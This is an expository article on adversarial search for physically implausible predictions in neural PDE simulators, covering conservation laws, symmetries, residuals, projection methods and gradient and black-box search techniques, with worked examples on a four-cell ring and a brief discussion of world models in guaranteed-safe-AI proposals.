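# Adversarial search for physically implausible predictions in neural simulators

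## Neural simulators and why their errors are hard to check

A neural simulator is a neural network that predicts how a physical system will behave, for example how air flows past a wing or how light scatters inside a lens. Conventional programs, called solvers, compute this behavior from the governing equations, usually partial differential equations, which relate how a quantity changes in time to how it varies in space. A neural simulator instead learns from examples, usually produced by a solver, and then gives its answer in a fraction of the time. A network used in place of a solver is called a surrogate, and the solver whose output counts as correct is called the reference solver.

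Adversarial search tests such networks by looking for the inputs on which they do worst, rather than drawing inputs at random. If the correct outputs are unavailable, the search program needs another way to judge which predictions are worst. Every correct output obeys certain physical laws, such as conservation of mass, so the program can look for inputs on which the prediction violates one. It is much less clear whether finding a violation, or finding none after a long search, indicates how accurate the network is.

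### A ring of four cells

A small example helps to fix the terms. The advection-diffusion-reaction equation describes a substance that drifts with a current, spreads out and decays:

∂u/∂t + v ∂u/∂x = D ∂²u/∂x² − λu

Here u is the concentration, v the speed of the current, D the strength of diffusion and λ the decay rate. *Can We Formally Verify Neural PDE Surrogates?* (Baheri and Laguna Peralta, 2026) uses this equation to test small neural simulators on a periodic domain, a line whose ends join to form a ring.

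In the simplest case, v and D are both zero and the substance only decays. Suppose a ring of four cells has concentrations u = (1, 2, 3, 2), and the decay rate times the time step is 0.1. Each concentration is multiplied by e^(−0.1), or about 0.905, so the correct next state is (0.905, 1.81, 2.715, 1.81) and the mean falls from 2 to 1.81. The mean would fall by the same factor with a current and diffusion, because they only move the substance around the ring.

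Anyone can check a prediction for this ring with a pocket calculator. The problems for which people build neural simulators are not like that.

### Three kinds of network

Neural operators take a whole function as input and return another. On the ring, the input would be the current concentration everywhere and the output the concentration everywhere one step later. *Fourier Neural Operator for Parametric Partial Differential Equations* (Li, Kovachki and colleagues, 2020) introduced the Fourier neural operator (FNO). Each of its layers splits the field into waves of different lengths, multiplies the long waves by learned weights, discards the short ones and converts the result back into a field. The layer then adds a learned pointwise transformation of its input and applies a nonlinear function. Every wave spans the whole domain, so a single layer connects distant points. The review *Physics-Informed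 Neural Networks and Neural Operators for Parametric PDEs* (2025) emphasizes this advantage. On a fluid-flow problem with a 256 × 256 grid, the FNO took 0.005 seconds, compared with 2.2 seconds for the solver. DeepONet, the other main kind of neural operator, uses a "branch" network to process the input function and a "trunk" network to process the location where the user wants the answer.

Mesh-based graph networks suit shapes that do not fit a regular grid. Solvers cover these shapes with a mesh of small triangles or tetrahedra, finer where more detail matters. *Learning Mesh-Based Simulation with Graph Networks* (Pfaff, Fortunato and colleagues, 2020) introduced MeshGraphNets, a DeepMind model that treats the mesh as a graph. An encoder turns the state at each mesh point, and the relative position along each edge, into vectors. In each of fifteen rounds of message passing, the network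 updates every edge's vector using those of its two end points, then every point's vector using those of its edges. A decoder uses the resulting vectors to predict how fast the state at each point is changing, and a simple integration rule gives the next state. For water flowing round a cylinder, one step took 23 milliseconds, compared with 820 for the solver.

A physics-informed network represents the solution to an equation, taking a place and a time as input and giving the concentration there as output. Training reduces the residual, which is what remains when the prediction is substituted into the governing equation. For the decaying ring, the residual is ∂u/∂t + λu, and the exact solution makes it zero everywhere. The basic method needs no solver data, but it does need a known equation. It also solves only one case at a time, so a new starting state means training a new network, as Li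 and colleagues point out. Some neural operators add a residual term to their ordinary training objective.

### Rollouts and test error

Pfaff and colleagues trained MeshGraphNets on single time steps. To predict further ahead, a program repeatedly feeds the network its own output as the next input. Errors compound over this longer prediction, called a rollout. In the cylinder flow, the root mean square error was 0.00234 after one step, 0.0063 over 50 steps and 0.041 over the full 600. The rollouts stayed stable and looked plausible even for thousands of steps, so someone watching the videos would have had little reason to suspect that the error was growing.

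The ring shows the simplest way for this to happen. Suppose a network multiplies every cell by 0.915 when the correct factor is 0.905. Its prediction is about 1% too high after one step and roughly three quarters too high after fifty. *Learning to Simulate Complex Physics with Graph Networks* (2020) describes a further problem with real networks. Their training data contain only clean states from the solver, but a rollout soon produces slightly wrong ones. The network has never trained on such states and may make larger errors on them, which make the next input even less accurate. The usual remedy, adding noise to the training inputs, reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. *MultiScale MeshGraphNets* (2022) calls accurate one-step prediction necessary but not sufficient for an accurate rollout. *Context-aware Learned Mesh-based Simulation via Trajectory-Level Meta-Learning* (2025)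 still found clear error accumulation in step-by-step MeshGraphNets, though not in its own method, which predicts whole trajectories.

Developers measure accuracy on held-out data, which are solver runs not used in training. Pfaff and colleagues used 1,000 trajectories per problem for training, 100 for validation and 100 for testing. The held-out test error is the average distance between prediction and solver output on the test set. It is a good estimate of the average error over the distribution from which the developers drew their inputs.

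A surrogate with a low average error can still be badly wrong on rare inputs, though. Suppose its relative error is 100% on one input in a thousand. Those failures add only a tenth of a percentage point to its average error. A test set of 100 random inputs would contain none of them about nine times in ten.

### The oracle problem

In software testing, an oracle is anything that supplies the correct output for a given input, and the oracle problem is the lack of one. *Domain-Validity-Gated Metamorphic Testing of Scientific ML Surrogates* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how this problem arises for neural simulators. Because the solver is slow, users want the surrogate for exactly those inputs on which nobody has run the solver, so they have no correct output to compare its prediction with. Li, Yang and colleagues call held-out rollout error "necessary but incomplete" as evidence,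 since a network with an acceptable average error may still violate relations that the physics requires.

In *Inductively Scalable, Single-Step Neural Surrogates for Wave-Scattering Inverse Problems*, Dove and Waller (2026) train surrogates for light scattering. Extrapolating from earlier studies, they estimate that conventional training of a surrogate with 1,000 input variables would take about a billion solver runs. At a tenth of a second each, that is more than three years of continuous computing. The estimate is for training, but checking such a surrogate by covering its input space with solver runs would impose the same kind of computational burden.

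Some oracle is usually available. An engineer can usually run a solver once to confirm a finished design, and Dove and Waller ran a fast two-dimensional solver throughout training, on about 8.3 million examples that a search had selected as hard for the network. For a surrogate, the oracle problem is mostly that the number of solver runs is limited, so someone has to choose which predictions to check. When a network learned from measurements of a real system and no trusted solver exists, the only oracle is another measurement, which may be impossible to get for a state the system has never been in.

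### When an optimizer chooses the inputs

Test inputs are sampled at random, but in many applications a program chooses the inputs. *Harnessing AI for Inverse Partial Differential Equation Problems* (2026), a review, describes a class of design methods in which a learned model replaces the solver inside an optimization loop. The optimizer proposes a design, the surrogate predicts its performance, and the optimizer revises the design and repeats the process. According to Dove and Waller, such a loop may need thousands to millions of simulations and passes through many unusual designs. They also report that surrogates with a low average loss typically remain severely wrong on a large number of inputs. Many of these inputs are orderly structures, such as ring-shaped resonators, that an engineer might well want but random sampling would almost never produce.

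There is a more basic trouble, for which Yang, Azizzadenesheli and Ren (2025), in *Deep Physics Prior for First Order Inverse Optimization*, give the algebra. Suppose a designer wants to produce a target field g. Write S(a) for the solver's output on design a, N(a) for the network's output, and Δ = S(a) − N(a) for the difference between them. Then

‖S(a) − g‖² = ‖N(a) − g‖² + 2⟨N(a) − g, Δ⟩ + ‖Δ‖²

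The left side measures how far the design actually misses the target. The optimizer minimizes only the first term on the right. When that term reaches zero, so does the middle term, and the true miss equals ‖Δ‖², the squared error of the surrogate at the chosen design. Nothing in the procedure keeps Δ small, so the optimizer cannot distinguish a design that is good from one that scores well because the surrogate wrongly predicts it will come close to the target.

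Yang and colleagues measured the effect on flow through a porous material, where the task was to find the permeability that yields a given pressure field. Gradient descent through an FNO from a random start missed the target pressure by a relative error of 0.876, too large for the answer to be useful. When they used a second network to confine the search to fields resembling the training data, the error fell to 0.023. A much slower statistical sampler, also with an FNO as its surrogate, reached 0.038. The FNO was therefore accurate enough for the task, and the large error came from optimizing through it without constraints. The size of the effect also depended on the problem. On a version of the data with only two permeability values, the unconstrained search reached an error of 0.052, compared with 0.011 for the constrained search.

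Engineers in other fields have met the same problem. *HFORD* (2026), on the design of inductors for millimetre-wave chips, uses the term "optimization illusion" for a design that meets its target almost exactly according to the surrogate but misses badly in the electromagnetic solver, even though the surrogate's held-out accuracy is good. *Inverse Modeling for Laser Pulse Shape Design in Inertial Confinement Fusion* (2026) warns that a network trained against a surrogate to generate laser pulses may exploit the surrogate's errors. It also shows that the apparent miss and the true miss can differ by no more than the surrogate's error at that pulse, but this bound is reassuring only if that error is known. Adversarial search does even more damage. In *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins*, Roy, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026) took four neural operators with test errors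 of 1.3 to 1.5% and raised the error to between 37 and 63% by changing a few sensor readings within physical bounds.

A surrogate does not necessarily fail as soon as it leaves its training data. When Pfaff and colleagues tested their airfoil network on steeper angles and faster flows than it had trained on, the rollout error rose only from 11.5 to 12.4 and 13.1, respectively. But they chose those conditions by moving one familiar parameter a little further. An optimizer can change all the inputs at once, in whatever direction improves its objective.

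### World models in safety arguments

The same weakness matters for a proposal in AI safety. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that testing alone cannot justify high confidence in a powerful AI system, and that developers should supply a quantitative guarantee. The proposed scheme has three parts: a world model that predicts what the system's actions will do, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification. The proof is by definition relative to the world model, so if the model underestimates how hot a reactor gets, a controller with a valid proof of safety can still overheat the reactor.

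Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide. A trained black-box simulator is at level 1, one step above having no world model, and models formally verified as sound abstractions of physical law are at level 4. They also show, in a simple case, that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a property proved over n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. For ε = 0.001 and n = 1,000, this lower bound is about 37%. The limit on ε has to hold in the situations that the AI system brings about, and held-out testing does not measure the error there. Because a controller trained against the model is itself an optimizer, it may settle on the actions that the model gets wrong.

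They respond to the objection that the world is too complex to model by arguing that the proof can account for a world model's uncertainty, and that every safety strategy rests on assumptions, which a world model at least makes explicit. This seems right, but it doesn't explain how anyone would find out that a learned model's uncertainty estimates are too small.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on this idea since 2024, in a programme that Dalrymple founded. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explained that he had cancelled the machine-learning phase because general AI systems were improving so fast that he expected many of the needed capabilities to arrive anyway. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised programme thesis of May 2026, moves £18 million from that phase to tools for mathematical modelling and proof, and makes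 cybersecurity the first application. The programme runs to the end of 2027. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page lists a call for proposals that are reviewed quarterly, and the current cycle closes on 31 October 2026. The agenda still includes later work on physical systems, with guarantees "relative to a formal model", and on models of climate, epidemics and the economy. For these three kinds of model, Ammann suggests that verification may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness.

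## What makes a prediction physically implausible

An invariant is a statement that is true of every correct solution to a problem, such as "the total mass stays the same". A violation is the amount by which a prediction breaks the invariant, and a program can usually compute this amount from the input and the prediction alone.

### Totals and balances

In a closed system, some totals never change. If u is the state that goes into the network, û the state that comes out and Δx the width of a grid cell, the violation is

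V = |Σ ûᵢ Δx − Σ uᵢ Δx|

To calculate total energy, *PhysMetrics.Weather* (2026), a test suite for machine-learned weather models, adds up the heat, gravitational energy, latent heat of moisture and kinetic energy of the wind in every grid cell at every pressure level. A simpler check uses the total mass of dry air, which stays constant over the days of a forecast. A trend in the predicted total means that the model is creating or destroying air.

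Most systems are open, and their totals have to balance instead. For a quantity with flux f through the boundary and a source s inside (negative where the quantity disappears),

d/dt ∫ u dx = −∮ f·dn + ∫ s dx

The violation is the difference between the two sides. The decaying ring has no boundary and s = −λu, so its mean falls from 2 to 1.81. In *Improving AI weather prediction models using global mass and energy conservation schemes*, Sha, Schreck and colleagues (2025) require the change in the atmosphere's total water over six hours to equal evaporation minus precipitation. Checking this requires the flows as well as the total, so they trained their network to predict precipitation, evaporation and radiation too. If the predictions don't balance, the error may be in the total or in the flows.

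### Inequalities

Densities, pressures and concentrations cannot be negative, so the violation is how far the lowest predicted value falls below zero. Sha and colleagues mention weather models that predict negative humidity. Where a maximum principle holds, the highest value cannot rise, as when a substance spreads out and nothing adds to it. The violation is then max(0, max û − max u).

*Invariant preservation in machine learned PDE solvers via error correction* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2023) lists further inequalities for equations of the form ∂u/∂t + ∇·f(u) = 0 with a single unknown u. In one dimension, the total variation, ∫|∂u/∂x| dx, never grows, so a prediction with new ripples violates this rule. Another inequality is a mathematical version of the second law of thermodynamics, with the entropy at each point defined as −|u|^p for p greater than 1. In a closed system, the total entropy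 stays constant while the solution is smooth and rises once a shock forms, so any fall is a violation. A shock run backwards in time would violate this inequality even though it would conserve mass and keep every density positive.

Such rules depend on the equation. McGreivy and Hakim point out that systems with several unknowns may have no nonlinear invariants at all.

### Symmetries

If the physics respects a transformation T, such as a reflection, transforming the input should transform the output in the same way. The violation is ‖N(Tu) − T N(u)‖, where N is the network and u is the input. Measuring it generally takes two runs, but one is enough when the input is its own mirror image, because the output must then be symmetric too.

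By Noether's theorem, a continuous symmetry implies a conserved quantity in certain physical systems. McGreivy and Hakim warn that no such theorem holds for discrete systems, so a network with perfect reflection symmetry can still lose mass. *Geometric and Physical Constraints Synergistically Enhance Neural PDE Surrogates* (2025) therefore builds symmetries and conservation laws into a network as separate constraints.

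### The residual and known limits

Physics-informed networks use the residual in training, but it can also test any network's prediction when the governing equation is known. With a current and diffusion included, the ring's residual is

r = ∂û/∂t + v ∂û/∂x − D ∂²û/∂x² + λû

and the violation is its average size. This is the most demanding check of all: if a problem has only one solution, a field with zero residual everywhere and the right starting and boundary values is that solution. In practice, programs evaluate the residual at a finite set of points. Jagtap (2026), in *The limits of exactness*, argues that exact derivatives at those points do not guarantee lawful behavior overall. A predicted density can dip below zero between them, for example.

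In some special cases, the correct prediction is known in advance. If no time passes, the state must not change, so *Physics is the Best Teacher* (2026) requires that ψ(u, 0) = u, where ψ(u, Δt) is the predicted state after a time Δt. A network can violate even this condition. Conventional step-size control assumes that smaller steps produce smaller errors, but *Recovering Physical Dynamics from Discrete Observations via Intrinsic Differential Consistency* (2026) cautions that this may not hold for neural models. A state in equilibrium must also stay unchanged, and the size of the violation is how far the network moves it.

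A prediction can also be implausible because it breaks a speed limit. If signals travel no faster than c, the state at a point after time t depends only on the input within a distance ct. The size of the violation is how much the prediction at that point changes when the input farther away is changed. Each layer of an FNO connects the whole domain, so its structure does not prevent such violations. Some equations have no speed limit. In the ordinary diffusion equation, a disturbance immediately affects every point, though the effect is tiny far away.

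### A bad prediction on the ring

Suppose the input is again (1, 2, 3, 2), with decay only, and a network predicts (−0.05, 1.95, 2.80, 1.70). The correct answer is (0.905, 1.81, 2.715, 1.81).

- **Balance:** the total should fall from 8 to 7.24, but the prediction adds up to 6.40, a violation of 0.84.
- **Positivity:** the first cell is 0.05 below zero.
- **Reflection:** the second and fourth cells start out equal and should stay equal, but they differ by 0.25.

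The first prediction has a root mean square error of 0.49. A second prediction, (1.81, 1.81, 1.81, 1.81), has the right total, is positive in every cell and is symmetric, yet its error is 0.64. Choosing between the two by counting broken laws would therefore favor the less accurate one. Checking the residual would reveal the problem with the second prediction, because its first cell has risen from 1 to 1.81 under an equation that allows only decay.

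### Implausible, inaccurate, unstable

A prediction is inaccurate if it is far from the correct solution, and implausible if it breaks a law that the correct solution obeys. Every implausible prediction is therefore wrong, but the error may be tiny. Sha and colleagues say forecasts that break conservation laws "are not necessarily inaccurate", although a steady violation can make the simulated climate drift.

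Which of two networks is more accurate can depend on whether error is measured over a single step or a whole rollout. *Do Neural PDE Solvers Learn the Right Dynamics?* (2026) compares two versions of a network and finds that, from almost every starting state, the one with larger single-step errors had the lower rollout error. This is possible because new errors can partly cancel old ones.

Instability is a property of a whole rollout. McGreivy and Hakim call a solver stable if the size of the state at time T stays below a fixed multiple of its initial size. By this definition, a network that always predicts zero is stable. A network can conserve the total and still be unstable. On a ring without decay, for example, it could double each cell's distance from the mean at every step. After ten steps, (1, 2, 3, 2) would become (−1022, 2, 1026, 2), which still sums to 8.

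*When a neural surrogate cannot accelerate a solver* (2026) ran fourteen surrogates inside a working simulation and found that their test errors also did not predict how long the runs would stay stable. When the network predicted energy and momentum, the density collapsed at step 2. Holding those two fixed extended the run to about step 170, when a slow drift in the electron fraction, a measure of the matter's composition, ended it.

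Sometimes the input causes the violation. If the ring starts at (−1, 2, 3, 2), even the exact solution violates positivity, with −0.905 in its first cell. A violation counts against the network only if the input is admissible, meaning that the real system could start from it and the invariant applies to it.

### Why accurate networks still break laws

In *Prediction Is Not Physics*, a Yale course project, Bukowski, Kothari and colleagues (2026) trained a diffusion model on three simple mechanical systems. The model generates the next change of state by starting from random noise and removing it in stages. The fluctuation in the table is the standard deviation of the energy within a trajectory.

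| System | Rollout mean squared error | True energy fluctuation | Predicted energy fluctuation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projectile | 0.0018 | 0.000015 | 0.11 | 7,500 |
| Pendulum | 0.00034 | 0.00000063 | 0.023 | 36,000 |
| Mass on a spring | 0.0064 | 0.0000011 | 0.025 | 23,000 |

These fluctuations occurred even though a correction pushed the state s back towards its initial energy H₀ during sampling:

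s ← s − (H(s) − H₀) ∇H(s) / ‖∇H(s)‖²

Here H is a second network's estimate of the energy. A single correction step brings the energy only approximately back to H₀, and the estimate is itself slightly wrong.

The ratios exaggerate the problem because true energy is constant in all three systems, so the denominators are little more than numerical error. Starting energies in the pendulum data span about 14 units, and a fluctuation of 0.023 is less than 0.2% of that. A mean squared error of 0.00034 corresponds to typical errors of roughly 0.02 in the state, which should shift the energy by a few hundredths. The network predicted energy about as accurately as everything else, but the physics requires energy to be exactly constant. The trajectories last only one second, about half a pendulum cycle, and Bukowski and colleagues trained one model per condition.

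In optics, networks with similar prediction errors can also differ in how well they conserve energy. *Physics-constrained neural networks for surrogate modeling of lossless periodic structures* (2026) compares two networks with similar mean squared errors, between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶. The network with energy conservation built in conserved energy to about 10⁻⁶, while the other had substantially larger violations.

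An average error can also hide a violation in a part of the field that contributes little to the average. *Predictivity and Utility of Neural Surrogates of Multiscale PDEs* (2026) ran an FNO on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a standard chaotic test problem. The energy in the long waves stayed fairly close to the truth, but the network kept energy in the very short waves, where the true solution has almost none.

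### Penalties and projection

One way to make a network more lawful is to add the violation to the training objective as a penalty. A stricter way is projection, which replaces each prediction with the nearest state that obeys the law. Yadav, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Constrained Neural Surrogate for Domain Growth Prediction in Systems with Conserved Kinetics*, compared the two on the Cahn–Hilliard equation, which describes how a mixture separates into regions rich in one substance or the other. The state ψ is the difference between the two densities, and its mean never changes. If f(ψ) is the raw output and ⟨·⟩ the mean over the grid, the projected prediction is

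ψ̂ = f(ψ) − ⟨f(ψ)⟩ + ⟨ψ⟩

The projection adds the same constant to every cell. The projected network kept the mean fixed to machine precision, and its R² stayed above 0.8 (1 is a perfect prediction, and 0 is no better than predicting the average everywhere). With only the penalty, R² fell to nearly zero and the mean drifted by about 0.05 by time 2,000, which turned a 50:50 mixture into roughly 47.5:52.5.

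The penalty was probably too weak because it squares the drift at each step. A drift of 0.05 over about 2,000 steps is 0.000025 per step, which squares to less than 10⁻⁹. A penalty that small hardly affects training, but the drift keeps the same direction and adds up.

It is less clear that the drift caused the loss of accuracy. Most values of ψ are near +1 or −1, so an offset of 0.05 would by itself lower R² by less than 0.01. Either the altered composition caused the regions to form in the wrong places, or the retrained network was worse in other ways. Yadav and colleagues removed the projection from both training and rollout, so we can't tell from their comparison which explanation is right.

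Projection guarantees only the law it enforces, so every projected prediction passes a test of that law but may still violate others. On the ring, correcting the total of the first bad prediction adds 0.21 to each cell and gives (0.16, 2.16, 3.01, 1.91). The error falls only from 0.49 to 0.44, and the second and fourth cells still differ by 0.25. The third cell now exceeds 3, so the corrected prediction violates the maximum principle, which the raw prediction obeyed.

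Conventional solvers face a similar conflict. McGreivy and Hakim explain that the only known schemes preserving all the inequalities on their list are at most first-order accurate, so halving the grid spacing only about halves the error. They also found that correcting a total can reduce accuracy in an open system if the boundary flows are poorly known. Yadav and colleagues' formula extends to any linear total, but they leave nonlinear invariants such as energy to future work.

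### Invariants that nobody supplied

For a system known only from measurements, there may be no list of laws to check. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *ConCerNet*, train a network H to produce nearly equal values along each trajectory and different values on different trajectories. They then take the predicted rate of change f and remove the part that would alter H:

f̃ = f − ∇H (∇H·f) / ‖∇H‖²

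Unlike Yadav and colleagues' formula, this method also works for nonlinear invariants, although the time-stepping program can still introduce a small drift. For a planet orbiting a star, the method cut the mean squared error from 0.794 to 0.140 and the violation from 0.016 to 0.0052.

A planet conserves both energy and angular momentum, and Zhang and colleagues note that any combination of the two is also constant. Their method therefore cannot guarantee which conserved quantity it will find. In practice, the learned function matched angular momentum more closely than energy.

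Bukowski and colleagues tested whether constancy is enough to identify a system's energy. The training objective of their "conservation discovery network" penalizes changes in the output between consecutive steps. It also penalizes too little variation between trajectories, which rules out a function that is the same everywhere. The squared correlation between the learned quantity and the true energy was 0.711 for the projectile, 0.00056 for the pendulum and 0.0002 for the spring. When they added a term that matched the output to the known energy at the start of each trajectory, all three values rose to at least 0.996, but this term can only be used if the energy is already known.

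*From Flow-Box Invariants to Global Conservation Laws* (Adriazola, Kevrekidis and colleagues, 2026) starts from the theorem that a system with d state variables has d − 1 independent conserved quantities near any point where it is moving. A projectile has four state variables, so it has three such quantities, including its energy and its horizontal velocity.

The pendulum and the spring have only two variables each, so any exactly conserved quantity must be a function of the energy. The near-zero correlations with energy therefore cannot mean that the network found a separate conservation law. It may have learned a function that rises and then falls as energy increases, or just a quantity that changes slowly. The second is easy because almost any smooth quantity barely changes during a 0.005-second step.

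False laws are a particular risk in chaotic systems. *From Data to Laws* (Ray, 2026) reports that methods for finding conservation laws often find near-constants in chaotic systems that have no such law. To avoid this, Ray trains ten times from different starting points, then rejects any candidate that varies too much along a trajectory or too little between trajectories. On nine test systems, this method found a law in all four that have one and none in the other five. However, Ray created the benchmark, and the method uses formulas chosen for each system. For the predator–prey model, these include logarithms, which appear in the model's invariant.

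Even a correctly learned invariant may hold only in the region the training data came from. Adriazola and colleagues show that local conservation laws can disappear one after another as the region grows. An adversarial search tends to move towards unusual states, where a violation may mean that the learned invariant no longer holds, even though the simulator is correct.

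## Searching with gradients and with black-box optimizers

Once there is a formula for the violation, a program can search for inputs that make it large. Let A be the set of admissible inputs and V(a) the violation in the network's prediction for input a. The program tries to

maximize V(a) over all a in A

If a search can call the reference solver as well as the network, it can maximize the error ‖N(a) − S(a)‖, where N is the network, S is the solver, and a is the input. Most published searches start from an ordinary input and look for a change δ, within a fixed limit ε, that makes the prediction as bad as possible.

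### A moving reference

Changing the input also changes the correct answer. *Solver-Integrated Adversarial Attacking and Training of Neural Operators* (Sun, 2025) distinguishes three quantities that a search could maximize. The last column gives their values for a perfect network on the decaying ring when the search raises the third cell from 3 to 3.3.

| Quantity | Reference field | Score of a perfect network |
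|---|---|---|
| ‖N(a + δ) − N(a)‖ | the network's original prediction | 0.27 |
| ‖N(a + δ) − S(a)‖ | the solver's output for the original input | 0.27 |
| ‖N(a + δ) − S(a + δ)‖ | the solver's output for the changed input | 0 |

Only the comparison with S(a + δ) measures error. Comparing the network's new prediction with its original one can hide errors, because a network that ignores its input and always predicts the same field would score zero.

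A violation score doesn't have this problem, because the program evaluates the law at the changed input. The ring's total should fall to 0.905 times the changed input's total, so a perfect network scores zero, and computing the score doesn't require a solver.

Maximizing the residual is another option that needs no solver. Sun objects that a small residual does not guarantee that a prediction is close to the solver's output, and that many neural operators predict only the final state, so the program cannot compute the time derivatives in the equation.

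### Projected gradient ascent

During training, backpropagation computes how the loss changes with each of the network's weights. The same procedure can compute how the violation changes with each input value. Projected gradient ascent uses this as follows:

1. Start from an admissible input, usually with a small random change.
2. Run the network and compute V.
3. Backpropagate to get the gradient g, which gives the rate at which V rises as each input value increases.
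4. Move the input a short way uphill, using g itself, g rescaled to a fixed length, or only the signs of its entries.
5. Replace the result with the nearest admissible input. This is the projection.
6. Repeat, then restart from other points and keep the worst input found.

Suppose a network for the decaying ring predicts 0.905u + 0.01u² in each cell, where the second term is a small error that grows with the concentration. The predicted total is then too high by V = 0.01 Σ uᵢ², which is 0.18 for the input (1, 2, 3, 2). The gradient of V is 0.02u, or (0.02, 0.04, 0.06, 0.04) at this input. If admissible inputs must have a total of 8 and no negative cells, the search can't raise every cell. Subtracting the gradient's mean from each component keeps the total fixed and gives the direction (−0.02, 0, 0.02, 0), which moves some of the substance from the first cell to the third.

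Moving half a unit gives (0.5, 2, 3.5, 2), with V = 0.205, and moving another half gives (0, 2, 4, 2), with V = 0.24. The search then empties the second and fourth cells and ends at (0, 0, 8, 0), where V is 0.64 and the network predicts a total of 7.88 instead of 7.24. Random sampling around the original input would be very unlikely to produce this state.

The method fails where V is flat. For example, the positivity violation is zero for every prediction without negative values, so its gradient gives no direction until a prediction contains a negative value. Minimizing the lowest predicted value works better because it has a slope even when it is positive. Sun points out a similar problem with comparing the network's output to its original prediction. The gradient is zero at δ = 0, so the search has to start from a small nonzero change.

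Maximizing the true error is also difficult because the solver's output, like the network's, depends on the input. Suppose a network for the ring is always 0.01 too high in every cell. Changing the input cannot increase this error, so the correct gradient is zero. But a program that treats the solver's output as fixed will compute a positive gradient and keep raising the concentrations without increasing the error. To avoid this, the program needs the solver's derivative as well as its output, but many solvers cannot supply the derivative. For a conservation law, the correct total is usually a simple formula, so its derivative is easy to compute.

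In Sun's experiments, searches that used the solver more were generally stronger. On one Navier–Stokes fluid-flow example, the search raised the loss from 34.8 to 263.9.

### Gradients through a rollout

In a rollout, the starting state affects the final violation through every step in between. By the chain rule,

∇V(u₀) = J₀ᵀ J₁ᵀ … Jₙ₋₁ᵀ ∇V(uₙ)

where Jₖ is the matrix of derivatives of the network's output at step k with respect to its input. Multiplying so many matrices together tends to make the gradient either tiny or enormous.

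The gradient vanishes when each step shrinks differences. If a network multiplies every cell of the ring by 0.915, only about 1% of the gradient is left after 50 steps, and about 10⁻²³ of it after 600. Rescaling restores the gradient's length but not the information lost to rounding. The small gradient is correct, since the starting state has almost no effect on the end of such a rollout. A better approach is to add up the violations over all the steps, or to search directly for a bad intermediate state and then check that the network can reach it.

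The gradient explodes when each simulation step amplifies differences, as in chaotic systems. If differences double at every step, the gradient grows by a factor of about 10¹⁵ over 50 steps. It is then accurate only for extremely small changes to the input, so it can't predict the effect of any change large enough to be useful. The real system amplifies differences too, so a search that uses the original solution as its reference will mostly measure chaos. Conservation laws are more useful references because they hold on every trajectory, however chaotic.

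A network that resets negative densities to zero after each step can block the gradient, because a small change to a value below zero doesn't affect the output. Backpropagation also needs the intermediate results of the whole rollout, so the program must store or recompute them.

There is little published evidence on how much these problems matter for neural simulators. Sun found that replacing the old change with a new full-size one at each iteration worked well on two simpler problems, but could be too aggressive for a Navier–Stokes network that runs step by step, where adding up small changes was more stable.

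### Early gradient searches

Adesoji and Chen (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness for Fourier Neural Operators*, describe their work as the first study of adversarial robustness in scientific models of this kind. They updated the change to the input by

δ ← clip(δ + α sign(∇ loss), −ε, ε)

where the clip function cuts each value back to the range from −ε to ε. Each search took ten steps of length α = ε/10 and had ten restarts. They tested FNOs on 100 inputs for each of three problems: Burgers' equation (a simple model of viscous flow), flow through a porous material, and Navier–Stokes.

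The mean squared error rose faster than ε on the first two problems, which Adesoji and Chen take as a sign that FNOs may be too sensitive. But if an error grows in proportion to ε, its square grows as ε², so we would expect this from any smooth network with imperfect slopes. For Navier–Stokes, they report in their results section that the error grew more slowly than ε, but in their conclusion they describe the growth as seemingly cubic.

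Adesoji and Chen meant to measure the right quantity, the distance between the network's prediction and the solver's output for the changed input, but could compute it only for Navier–Stokes. On the other two problems, the solver needed a finer grid than the network used, so they generated 5,000 or 10,000 random fields and gave the solver whichever one was closest to the changed input. The network and the solver therefore received different inputs, and part of the measured error came from that difference. They say that using the exact solver may be one reason for the slower growth on Navier–Stokes.

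More recently, Zhang, Song and colleagues tested networks from a wider range of sciences in *Scientific AI systems require domain-aware robustness validation* (*Cell Reports Physical Science*, July 2026). The networks were built for climate modeling, quantum chemistry, fluid dynamics, quantum chromodynamics (the theory of the force between quarks) and wireless communications. They report that small, structured changes destabilized predictions in all five fields, even for models that are accurate under normal conditions, and that the pattern of failure differed between fields.

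*Is AI Robust Enough for Scientific Research?* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2024), a preprint by the same group on the same five fields, compares the effect of a single gradient step with that of random noise of equal size. The chemistry test has the most reliable reference, because Zhang and colleagues reran the quantum-chemistry program after moving the atoms of a methane molecule by about 1%. The network's energies and forces were far from the recomputed values, especially after the gradient step. But the network was trained on only 160 snapshots of the molecule, so a better-trained one might do much better.

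The references in the wing and weather tests are weaker. For a network that predicts the pressure on a wing, they moved points on the surface by 3% and compared the predictions with the solver's pressures at the original points. The error was generally below 10% with random noise and reached 20% in some cases with the gradient step. But pressure varies along a wing, so even a correct network would have predicted different values at the moved points. In the weather test, they changed the state by about 5% at every step of the forecast and compared the result with the actual weather. A conventional weather model's forecast would also have moved away from the actual weather under the same changes, but they did not run one for comparison.

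The chromodynamics network has only one input, a temperature. Near 0.24 GeV, random noise caused a larger error than the gradient step, because the steepest direction at the start did not lead to the worst point within range. Longer searches therefore take many small steps and restart from different places.

### Differential evolution

A black-box optimizer needs only to run the network and read its predictions. Differential evolution does this with a population of candidate inputs that it improves over many generations. Roy and colleagues used it on their four neural operators, allowing the search to change at most k of the 102 input values. Each candidate is a list of k pairs, with each pair giving the position of an input and its new value. The search works as follows:

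1. Spread 40k candidates over the allowed range.
2. For each candidate, create a challenger x_best + F(x₁ − x₂), where x_best is the best candidate so far, x₁ and x₂ are two others chosen at random, and F is a random number between 0.5 and 1.
3. Round the positions to whole numbers and clip the values to their limits.
4. Run the network on the challenger, and keep it in place of the old candidate if its score is higher.
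5. Continue for up to 150 generations, or stop early if the best score no longer improves.

The differences between candidates set the step size, so the user doesn't have to choose it. The steps are long at first, when the candidates are far apart, and get shorter as the candidates gather around a good solution.

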